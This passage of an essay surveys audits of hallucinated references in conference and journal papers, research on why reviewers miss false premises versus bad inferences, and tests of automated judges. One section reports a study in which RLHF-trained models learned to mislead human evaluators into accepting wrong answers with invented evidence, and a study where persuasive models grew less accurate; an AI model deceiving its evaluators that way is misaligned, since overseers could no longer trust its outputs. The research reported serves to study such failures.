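A language model then searches the web for the title, authors and venue, and rates the reference as likely, uncertain or unlikely to be fabricated. One example in the documentation is "Efficient Neural Network Pruning Using Iterative Sparse Retraining", supposedly a 2019 paper. The model rates it "likely" because neither the databases nor the web search finds it. Another example cites the real paper "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" but gives its first author as Jian He instead of Kaiming He. The model rates this reference "unlikely" despite the error.

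The study counts a reference as hallucinated only if the work doesn't exist or its list of authors is substantially wrong. It ignores wrong years, wrong venues and small variations in names. Usually, fewer than 1% of a conference's references were likely hallucinations. Even so, about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 had at least two. Some papers had five or more, and a few affected papers had won awards.

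Even a small percentage of fake references can affect many papers because each paper has dozens of references. If 1% of references were fake and the fake ones were spread at random among papers with 40 references each, about 6% of the papers would contain two or more fake references.

### Other audits of computer science conferences

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing, in 2024 and 2025. Their program compared each cited title with those in several databases, using this measure:

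similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other) / (length of the longer title)

The check flagged a reference if no title matched it with a similarity score of at least 0.9, so a 60-character title could differ from the real one by up to six characters without being flagged. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They confirmed fake references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%).

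Nine out of ten flagged papers were therefore false alarms, often because the software had misread a PDF. The researchers confirmed a fake in 5% of papers with one flagged reference and 77% of papers with four or more. The number of affected papers is probably higher than 295, because the program checked only references that mentioned the ACL conferences or the preprint server arXiv.

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security venues. Their program flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people reviewed over about a month. The reviewers judged 739 of them invalid, in 604 papers. The share of papers with invalid references rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Some of these errors may not involve AI, since authors occasionally cited nonexistent works long before chatbots.

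The most widely reported count comes from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and fake references. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, its employees Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report finding 100 fake references in a scan of 4,841 NeurIPS papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that these references were in 53 papers.

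| Audit | Papers | What counts as affected | Share of 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | At least one fake reference | 2.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security venues | At least one invalid reference | 1.6% |
| Shmatko and colleagues (GPTZero) | NeurIPS | At least one fake reference | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | At least two likely fakes | About 5% |

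RefChecker's figure for NeurIPS is several times GPTZero's, even though RefChecker's excludes papers with only one fake reference. RefChecker uses a language model for the final check, whereas GPTZero's staff confirmed each case by hand. RefChecker may therefore have wrongly flagged more real references, or GPTZero may have missed more fakes. Nobody seems to have compared the two lists reference by reference.

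A smaller audit suggests that the problem was still growing in 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

### What the fake references looked like

Ansari classified GPTZero's 100 cases by their most prominent fault:

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Everything about the reference is invented | 66 |
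| Real and invented details are mixed, such as real authors with a false title | 27 |
| A working identifier or link leads to a different paper | 4 |
| The reference contains unfilled placeholders | 2 |
| The title is plausible but nonexistent | 1 |

The categories overlap, and Ansari did the sorting alone, so the exact numbers matter less than the examples. One reference credits a paper on virtual avatars to "John Smith and Jane Doe". Another lists the author as "Firstname Lastname", with a note that the link will follow. Anyone who read these entries should have noticed something wrong, so probably nobody read them. Invented references with a working link are harder to catch, because a reader who clicks it finds a real paper and may not compare the titles.

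A fake reference can originate in someone else's paper. One of the 100 also appeared in the first version of another group's paper and was corrected in later versions. Ansari suspects that a language model learned it from there, though an author could also have copied it directly. Courts have the same problem when lawyers find invented cases in earlier filings.

### What the reviewers had checked

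Three to five researchers reviewed each NeurIPS paper, and the conference had told them to flag hallucinations. GPTZero also found about 50 hallucinated references in papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Reviewers had rated some of those papers 8 out of 10.

Xu and colleagues surveyed 97 researchers and received 94 usable responses. Of those who reviewed papers, 76.7% said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted copying reference entries without checking them. So authors often leave the checking to reviewers, who often don't do it either. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' collection has 39 references. Spending two minutes looking up each one would take 78 minutes and show only whether the works exist.

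Audits of published papers can't show how many fake references reviewers catch, because the ones they catch are usually removed before publication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, come closest to an estimate. They compared 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references with their later journal versions. About 85% of the hallucinated references remained, so reviewers, editors and authors had together removed at most 15%.

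### Rejection after acceptance

Reviewers for the 2026 ACL conference found many nonexistent references, and the organizers rejected those submissions. They then ran an automated check on the final versions of the accepted papers, had experts confirm its findings, and found over 100 more papers that cited nonexistent literature. The program chairs rejected these too, although some authors might already have made travel plans. Their authors have to resubmit through the normal process.

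The chairs apply the rule whether a person or a model made up the reference. Sakai and colleagues, whose study appeared in the same conference's proceedings, had argued against immediate penalties because authors may pick up a fake entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. They would rather give authors a tool for checking references before they submit. ACL's rule is easier to enforce because the chairs don't have to establish where a reference came from. Authors can also avoid the penalty by looking up their references, wherever they found them.

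The chairs of ICLR 2026 were less strict, issuing guidelines that warned against fabricated citations. The publisher IEEE instead requires authors to disclose their use of AI, but readers can't tell from a disclosure which references are real.

### Two audits of journals

The largest audits of journals in 2026 give very different estimates of how common fake references are. For a letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

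Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They didn't classify individual references as fake. Instead, they measured how many matched no known work before language models came into wide use, treated that as the normal rate of error, and attributed the later excess to hallucination. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in these collections in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. The excess rates in August were:

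| Collection | Share of references estimated to be hallucinated |
|---|---|
| SSRN (social science preprints) | 1.91% |
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science preprints) | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |

Both audits used PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues' sample averages about 51 references per paper, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, less than a twentieth as many.

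Much of the gap probably comes from which references the studies checked. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the *Lancet* audit verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, about 97 million out of 126 million. A work that doesn't exist has no such number of its own, so the audit probably skipped many fakes. *Practical Neurology* also notes that the team estimated how many of its flagged references were fake, but not how many fakes it missed. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if anything besides language models made references harder to match after 2022.

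Their method could also miss some fakes. It accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited the same title, so a fake that enough authors copy will pass as real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that other papers cite but that match no real publication. A reader who looks up one of these entries may wrongly conclude that the publication exists.

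Neither audit looked for misgrounded citations, which predate chatbots and are probably far more common than invented references. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of medical publications in which almost 17% of the statements attributed to a source were inaccurate. About half of these errors were major, such as a claim that the source didn't support at all. Major errors therefore affected about 8% of attributions, some 30 times Zhao and colleagues' rate for hallucinated references in PubMed Central.

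### Whether a fake reference invalidates a paper

After GPTZero's scan, the NeurIPS board said that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate the content of the papers. It gave the example of an author who partly describes a real work to a language model and asks for a formatted reference. The author may have read the work and reported it accurately, and correcting the reference would let readers find it.

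In a sarcastically titled blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica Hullman (2026) replied that conferences should treat a hallucinated reference as seriously as a made-up experimental result. She argued that authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so excusing fake references means tolerating some invented evidence. In her view, machine learning researchers who don't check a model's references usually know the risk but don't make accuracy a priority.

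The board is right that a fake reference can be incidental. Suppose a paper's experiment finds that a new training method outperformed an old one, and the introduction cites a nonexistent survey to show that the topic is popular. The experiment supports the conclusion just as well without the survey. One reader of Hullman's post pointed out that health researchers routinely cite a study of a disease's burden just to explain why the disease is bad.

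But the board said only that determining the implications would take significantly more effort, which doesn't show that the references in the 53 papers were incidental. Someone would have to find each sentence that cites a fake work and check whether the paper's main claim depends on it.

Hullman's argument also applies when the fake reference is incidental, because readers take much else in a paper on trust, such as how the authors collected data and whether their code worked. Suppose a valid argument rests on ten such premises, each 99% probable. By Adams's bound, the conclusion is at least 90% probable. If a fake reference reduces a reader's trust in the authors and lowers the probability of each premise to 95%, the bound falls to 50%, even though the fake reference isn't one of the ten premises.

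It is hard to say how much an invented reference should lower confidence in the rest of a paper. Zhao and colleagues found that by August 2025 the rate of hallucinated references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. The moderators don't systematically check references, so this suggests that fake references often accompany other faults. But Hullman describes a friend who asked a model to fix the formatting of correct references just before a deadline. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as one of its authors. That mistake reveals little about how carefully the friend ran the experiments.

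Rejecting every paper with a fake reference makes sense as a penalty for not checking citations, like fining a lawyer for citing an invented case that happened to state the law correctly. Rejection doesn't show that the paper's conclusion lacks support.

### How often the fake source matters

No published study seems to have counted how often fake references support a paper's central claim. The audits count references and papers but don't examine the arguments. The best clue in the *Lancet* audit is that review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. A review draws its conclusions from the works it cites, so a fake reference is more likely to affect its conclusions than those of another paper.

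Resnik and Hosseini make a similar distinction. They argue that most citations give credit or background, but that citations in reviews and in studies of the literature itself "function as data". They imagine a review of a drug's side effects in which five of 100 articles mention a particular reaction, and all five are hallucinated. The finding about that reaction then has no evidence. They argue that this could count as fabricating data under US federal rules if the researcher used an AI tool and didn't check its output. Their category is narrower than essential premises, because an ordinary paper can also depend on one cited result.

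Topaz and colleagues want publishers to correct or retract papers when fake references compromise the conclusions, but Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

Authors sometimes say that real sources support the claims for which they cited invented references. In an article about the psychological burden of ileostomy, a type of bowel surgery, 12 of the 14 references were hallucinated. The author told Retraction Watch that she had accidentally submitted the wrong draft and had used published literature to support each claim. If so, replacing the references would fix the article. Until she supplies the right ones, readers have little besides her word to support the claims.

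### Fake evidence in ethics and public policy

Fake references were essential to a commentary on the Enhanced Games, a sports event that allows performance-enhancing drugs. In it, Demas wrote that the drugs' long-term medical risks are "well documented" and cited six sources. In *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction*, Arandjelović (2026) searched for them in Google Scholar, PubMed, the DOI registry and the journals themselves. Four did not exist. One of the two real sources was more than 40 years old. According to the other, studies definitively supported only one physical complication of steroid use, a harmful change in blood fats.

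Demas's claim was about the literature, so the missing literature directly undermines it. The drugs may still be dangerous, and Arandjelović agrees that they can cause serious harm. He also argues that Demas's moral conclusions wouldn't follow even if the risks were well documented, since people already accept many risks in sport. The commentary therefore fails a premise check and, in his view, an inference check too.

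Invented sources have also appeared in work for governments. Ansari mentions the MAHA report, a US government report on health that needed corrections, and a report by the consulting firm Deloitte that led to a refund of 98,000 Australian dollars.

False evidence can also reach policy through references that are all real. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* examined reviews that cite articles from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent research papers. One review, by Favier and colleagues, cited at least five such articles. In January 2023 the US government cited that review in a rule adding uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks.

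The citation alone doesn't show that the rule depended on the review, or that the review's conclusions depended on the paper-mill articles. To find that out, someone would have to trace the argument from the rule through the review to the original data. A reference checker would confirm only that the review and the articles exist.

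## Whether human reviewers check inferences more than premises

Judges, conference reviewers and journal editors have all accepted arguments with invented premises. One possible explanation is that they check whether an argument's steps follow but take its premises on trust, since checking a step requires only the text. Experiments only partly support this explanation, which predicts that reviewers catch most bad inferences and miss most false premises. People do miss false premises, but they are worse at catching bad inferences than it predicts.

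### Believable conclusions hide bad logic

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked students whether a conclusion followed from a short passage. They told the students to assume everything in the passage was true, which left only the inference to check.

Two of the arguments had the same premises: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive.

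- "Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive" is valid, but most people don't believe it.
- "Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes" is believable but invalid. The premises could still be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world.

The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each kind of argument in three experiments:

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
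|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions as often as valid ones. This tendency to judge an argument by its conclusion is called belief bias. It persisted in the second experiment among students who saw the premises without the surrounding passage, and in the third, where the instructions stressed logic more.

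The students did take logic into account. They accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 38 to 49 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable, but by at most 24 points when it was believable.

Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe two explanations for this pattern. One is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The other is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily.

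The students' accounts of their reasoning fit the first explanation fairly well. In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers or thought aloud. Of the 29 who accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that some of these explanations may be rationalizations. Lambell, Evans and Handley add in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* that belief mainly influenced the students who referred to the conclusion first.

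In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) again found belief bias. Their 157 participants were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

These results are evidence that people don't reliably check inferences. They don't measure how well people check premises, because the students were told to accept the premises.

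Outside the laboratory, an unbelievable conclusion is often a good reason to look for a false premise. But readers don't get that warning when an invented premise supports a believable conclusion. In *Lacey*, for example, the fake *Booth* case supported a conclusion that other courts had reached.

### False premises that readers could correct from memory

If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that Noah built it. Erickson and Mattson described this error, now called the Moses illusion, in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). The question contains a false presupposition, the unstated premise that Moses took animals on the Ark.

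In the first experiment, people fell for misleading questions about 52% of the time. The researchers checked whether participants knew the correct facts, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. The experiment used only four such questions, so the exact percentage means little.

People missed fewer errors when they read the material in a booklet. They missed about 36% of the errors in questions, and about 27% when they had to judge statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false. Asking people directly whether a statement is true may help, but they still miss some errors.

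People can miss a false name when it fits the question or resembles the correct name. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures with a story about water, but few people would miss the error if the question named Richard Nixon. People also usually accept a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, even though they know he was a jazz musician.

The Moses illusion supports the claim that readers overlook false premises, even ones they could easily correct from memory. A judge who reads the fabricated citation *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* in a brief has less information for spotting the error, because the name fits a suit against an airline and the judge remembers nothing that could contradict it.

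However, these experiments don't compare how well people check premises with how well they check inferences. A question about Moses contains no argument, so it has no inference to check.

### How mathematicians read a proof

Mathematicians are better than students at finding both kinds of error, at least in short proofs. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates to judge six proofs while a device tracked their eye movements.

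The reasoning in one of the proofs was correct except for the false statement that if a number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so does at least one of its prime factors. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. All the mathematicians judged the proof invalid, but only 55% of the students did.

So experts can catch a false premise inside an otherwise correct argument. This one was easy to test, though, because a reader could find the counterexample by trying a few numbers. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, watched eight mathematicians read proofs and found that they often tested statements on examples this way. The method works less well for a claim like "n² + n + 41 is always prime", which holds until n reaches 40, and it can't show whether a cited paper contains a theorem.

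The eye movements suggest that mathematicians put more work into the inferences as well. They often looked from one line back to the previous line and then forward again, apparently to work out how the two were connected. In the proof with the false statement, they did this 14.9 more times at steps that needed a justification than at steps that didn't. For students, the difference was 5.0.

Such a justification is often an unstated premise. To get from "there are finitely many" numbers of a certain kind to a list of them, the reader of the proof has to supply the fact that anything finite can be listed. Expert readers therefore uncover some premises while checking inferences. They are less likely to notice a problem with a premise that the author has stated clearly and attributed to a source, since it leaves no gap for them to fill.

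The mathematicians also disagreed about how much a proof may take for granted. They split six to six on a proof that relied on properties of the number *e*. One of them thought it was probably valid but had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood".

### When mathematicians trust a published theorem

Research mathematicians differ in how far they check the results they cite. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine of them for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*. Six said they sometimes read a proof to find out whether it was correct, although some may have been thinking of papers they had to referee. One of the six said he couldn't bring himself to use a result whose proof he couldn't follow, even if someone he greatly respected believed it.

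Two others said they generally assume that published proofs are correct. One had found mistakes in the literature but still didn't read with that possibility in mind. All nine read proofs mainly for ideas they could use in their own work, and a proof can supply a useful technique even if one of its premises is wrong.

In a survey of 118 American mathematicians by Mejia-Ramos and Weber, 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because an academic journal had published it. Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians' criteria for accepting theorems and proofs*, caution that few of the 118 were full professors and more than half had never refereed a paper.

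Dreher and Heinze surveyed 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious research institute in Germany. On average, they agreed most strongly that they accept a theorem after checking its proof step by step, and least strongly that they accept one because a refereed journal published it. But only a minority rejected every criterion except their own step-by-step check.

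Full professors relied on journals less than postdoctoral researchers did. Mathematicians who had refereed at least three papers also relied on journals less than those who had never refereed, although only seven people in the survey had never refereed. People who know how refereeing works may trust it less, or they may be more experienced at checking proofs.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos found in three experiments that an authority figure's name made arguments more persuasive in some situations, to mathematicians as well as students (*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*). Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a result because of an authority or a few examples, and that reading a proof doesn't always fully convince them (*How mathematicians obtain conviction*, 2014).

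Many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they rely on it without checking it themselves. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that this is reasonable because experts with different backgrounds check proofs in different ways. The argument depends on that difference, because if ten experts all follow the steps and none opens the cited papers, the tenth report adds little assurance that they contain the cited theorems.

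### What journal referees verify

Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals for *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010) and received 13 replies. Of the 11 editors who said how much a referee should check, six chose all the proofs and five chose some of them. One of the six added that he was happy when a referee checked some. On average, the editors thought 52.3% of referees did a good job of checking correctness.

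The sample is small, and the percentage is based on the editors' impressions. The questionnaire had no question about whether referees look up the theorems that a proof cites. One editor, however, described a system in which a first referee checks novelty, interest and references, and a second checks the proofs, so the referee who reads the references doesn't work through the steps that depend on them.

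*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews with editors and publishing staff and more than 100 referee reports. Referees typically spend eight to ten hours on a paper, and most papers have only one referee. Editors want the referee to be reasonably confident that the results are right, and several described this as a check of plausibility.

Most referees said they don't read proofs line by line. They look for the new or difficult parts and study those closely, along with anything suspicious. One interviewee said of a proof, "some parts of it I would never check, because they would seem so plausible". This suggests that referees skip many inferences as well as many premises.

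Referees check papers by established mathematicians less carefully, unless the author has moved into an unfamiliar area or has a reputation for mistakes. An editor in the earlier survey said that almost nothing needs checking when the author is well known, because correctness is then the author's concern.

Such accounts of refereeing may be inaccurate. In several studies, mathematicians said they skim a proof for its structure before reading the details, but Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, found no sign of skimming in the eye movements of experts reading research papers. Greiffenhagen's interviewees may likewise check more or less than they remember.

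First Proof's referees caught several false citations, but they knew that machines had written the proofs and that the problems could not be solved by citing a closely related result.

### Errors planted in medical papers

A more direct way to find out what reviewers catch is to give them a paper with known errors. Three trials did this with medical journals:

| Trial | Reviewers who took part | Planted errors | Average result |
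|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues (1998) | 203, for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major errors found |
| Godlee and colleagues (1998) | 221, for the *BMJ* | 8 weaknesses | About 2 found |
| Schroter and colleagues (2008) | 607, for the *BMJ* | 9 major and 5 minor in each of three papers | 2.6 to 3 of the 9 major errors found |

In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues gave reviewers a manuscript describing a fictitious trial of the drug propranolol for migraine. The results did not support the conclusions, but 68% of the reviewers failed to notice. They could have found this inference error by comparing two parts of the same text.

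Godlee, Gale and Martyn added weaknesses in design, analysis and interpretation to a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted. They mainly wanted to know whether reviewers found more weaknesses if they couldn't see the authors' names or had to sign their reports. Neither made a clear difference.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues planted errors in papers and found that training helped reviewers only slightly. The error reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Other planted errors included unjustified conclusions and an abstract that disagreed with the results.

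Most of these errors are closer to bad inferences than to false premises. A paper may truthfully describe a biased way of assigning patients but wrongly conclude that the treatment caused the difference between the groups. Reviewers need to know how clinical trials work to see this error, but they don't have to look anything up.

The trials therefore show that medical reviewers miss most inference errors. Reviewers may have noticed somewhat more errors than they reported, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may not bother to list the others. But that can't explain why the reviewers who recommended accepting Baxt and colleagues' paper found only about 17% of its major errors.

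None of the trials measured how often reviewers catch a false premise that they could expose only by consulting a source. Baxt and colleagues' paper described a trial that never took place, so every result in it was, in a sense, an invented premise. The researchers scored reviewers on whether they found the planted flaws, not on whether they suspected the data, which reviewers could hardly have checked without patient records.

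The nearest comparison comes from Zhao and colleagues' study of biology preprints, in which reviewers, editors and authors together removed at most 15% of hallucinated references before journal publication. In the planted-error trials, reviewers found about a quarter to a third of the major flaws. The lower rate for references fits the idea that premises get less checking, but the studies covered different fields and decades. The trials also measured what reviewers mentioned, while the preprint study measured what disappeared from the published paper.

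### People judging AI-written arguments

In 2024 Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported evidence that a model can also learn to write wrong answers that people approve, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly. The researchers used small models that are now long out of date.

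Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After the models' training, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems. The models had not become better at the tasks.

Some arguments for wrong answers used invented or selectively chosen evidence, which an evaluator could have caught by searching the passage. Others contained subtle errors about cause and effect. So the evaluators missed both false premises and bad inferences, but the study didn't measure which they missed more often.

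The claim about training is now in doubt. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the study's code in 2025 and reported serious bugs that could explain much of the result. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they didn't find the original effect. The evaluators in the original study still accepted many wrong answers, whatever caused the models to write them.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied persuasion on a much larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 models and reported their opinions before and after. Models were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on information, the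 share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

This doesn't show that the false claims persuaded participants. The same conversations contained many true claims, and participants were giving their opinions, not checking the arguments for errors. But the added inaccuracy evidently didn't cancel the persuasive effect of presenting many factual claims. A reader who treats the number of specific claims as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

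### Why people let premises pass

There are several explanations for why people accept false premises, and they lead to different predictions about when people will check.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) that people normally presume others are honest, without considering whether they might not be. They start to consider it when prompted by something such as an apparent motive to lie, an incoherent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. This presumption saves effort and is usually right, because most people tell the truth most of the time.

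Experiments on lie detection fit this account. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from about 24,000 people, who correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, partly because they tended to believe what they heard.

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that people constantly monitor what others tell them, with little effort. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where people trust each other not to collide but still keep track of where everyone is going. Listeners check whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the claim fits what they already believe.

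On this view, arguments are useful because they let a speaker convince someone who doesn't fully trust the speaker. The listener can see for themselves that the conclusion follows from premises they accept. An invented premise undermines this, because the listener accepts it on the speaker's word but may feel that the argument has made trust unnecessary.

A third explanation is that checking a premise usually takes much longer than following a step. This clearly matters to referees, who already spend a day or more on a paper. But it can't explain the Moses illusion, where the correction takes no time. Nor does it fully explain why so many students accepted the false statement about remainders, which they could have tested on 9 in a few seconds.

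Most of the evidence fits the explanation that people check what seems odd. They often miss the error in a question about Moses taking animals onto the Ark, but notice it when the question names Nixon. Students examine an argument's logic more when they don't believe its conclusion. Referees concentrate on suspicious steps, and lawyers used to look up an opponent's citation only if it looked strange or supported something unusual.

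This is compatible with the other explanations. Levine's triggers include a conflict with known facts, and Sperber and colleagues expect people to notice claims that don't fit their beliefs. Default trust applies to premises that seem normal, and the effort of checking helps determine how far people pursue a doubt.

People check what an argument depends on, as well as what looks odd. Referees examine the main steps of a proof because the result depends on them, and the special master in *Lacey* looked up the brief's authorities because they had nearly persuaded him. This is encouraging, because essential premises are the ones most worth checking. But a reviewer who checks only what looks odd will miss many of the premises a language model invents, since these tend to look exactly like real ones.

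### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment seems to compare how often the same reviewers catch false premises and bad inferences in otherwise identical arguments. Evans and colleagues varied the logic but told people to accept the premises. Erickson and Mattson tested false premises, but not within arguments. Most of the errors planted in the medical trials were inference errors. The claim that reviewers check inferences more than premises therefore rests on comparisons between studies with different readers, texts and tasks.

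A direct test would use four versions of one argument: a sound one, one with a false premise, one with an invalid step and one with both faults. Researchers would assign reviewers to the versions at random and ask them to identify any faults, since a verdict alone wouldn't show what they had noticed. Half the versions would need a believable conclusion and half an unbelievable one, to separate checking from belief bias.

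The false premises should also differ in how a reviewer could detect them. Some would contradict common knowledge, as in the Moses question. Others would fail a quick calculation, like the claim about remainders, and the rest would require the reviewer to open a cited source. If reviewers missed only the last group, the effort of opening sources would be the likely explanation. If they missed all three, making sources easier to look up wouldn't be enough. A record of which sources they opened would show whether they had skipped a source or misread it.

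## How automated judges handle false premises

Researchers have come closer to comparing how often automated judges catch false premises with how often they catch bad inferences, because these judges can grade thousands of labeled steps cheaply. Some are process reward models, which score each step, and others are LLM judges, which read an argument and write a verdict. The results don't support the simple view that judges check inferences well and premises badly.

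### Separate labels for facts and logic

Jacovi and colleagues, whose annotators judged facts and logic separately, released the labels in 2024 as REVEAL, a test for programs that verify reasoning. The annotators also marked whether each step was relevant and whether it stated an outside fact, drew an inference or did both. For the answer that gives Texas more people than California, the labels would look like this:

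| Step | Type | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Texas has 39.53 million people | Outside fact | Contradicted, if the passage gives the real figure of about 30 million |
| California has 39.24 million people | Outside fact | Fully supported, if the passage gives that figure |
| Thus Texas has more people | Inference | Correct |
| So the answer is Texas | Inference | Correct |

The researchers gave several programs the same steps and passages and compared their verdicts with the annotators'. They scored the programs by macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight, so a program can't do well by always choosing the most common label. A perfect score is 100.

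| Program | Does the passage support the step? | Does it support the step, contradict it or neither? | Does the inference follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier, trained to compare texts | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |

These programs are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. All four were better at deciding whether a passage supported a step than at judging logic. Jacovi and colleagues concluded that the programs checking the reasoning had more trouble with logic than with facts, and that the opposite was true of the models writing it.

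However, the researchers had already found the sources for the programs. Deciding whether a claim follows from a supplied passage is close to an inference check. The programs also did much worse when they had to distinguish passages that contradicted a claim from passages that didn't settle it. That distinction is important for invented premises, because a search for a nonexistent case usually finds no source that denies it. A lack of support proves little about whether a claim is false. When Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that the passages didn't support, they found that 19 were false and 21 were true.

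PaLM 2-L and GPT-3 both scored lower when asked for one verdict on a whole answer. PaLM 2-L scored 61.9 that way, but 76.4 when the researchers combined its verdicts on the separate steps. The same change raised GPT-3's score from 35.6 to 71.9.

### Knowledge errors and logical errors

In newer tests, judges must find the errors without being given any sources. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions to science questions and logic problems, written by 15 language models. Three annotators marked the first faulty step in each solution, if any, and its type. An error is "knowledge-based" if the step brings in a false outside claim, which makes it a false premise, and "logical" if the step draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from the available information.

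The researchers compared the four best process reward models with the four best LLMs. A judge could miss the faulty step, object too early to a step that was correct, or find the right one. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the first two kinds of result:

| Judges | Type of error | Missed | Objected too early | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward models | Knowledge | 67.2% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
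| Process reward models | Logical | 50.5% | 23.8% | 25.7% |
| LLMs | Knowledge | 28.9% | 23.8% | 47.3% |
| LLMs | Logical | 25.1% | 30.0% | 44.9% |

Each of the four process reward models missed knowledge errors (false premises) more often than logical errors, by 15 to 20 percentage points. The gap was only about four points for the LLMs, and they found the exact step slightly more often for knowledge errors.

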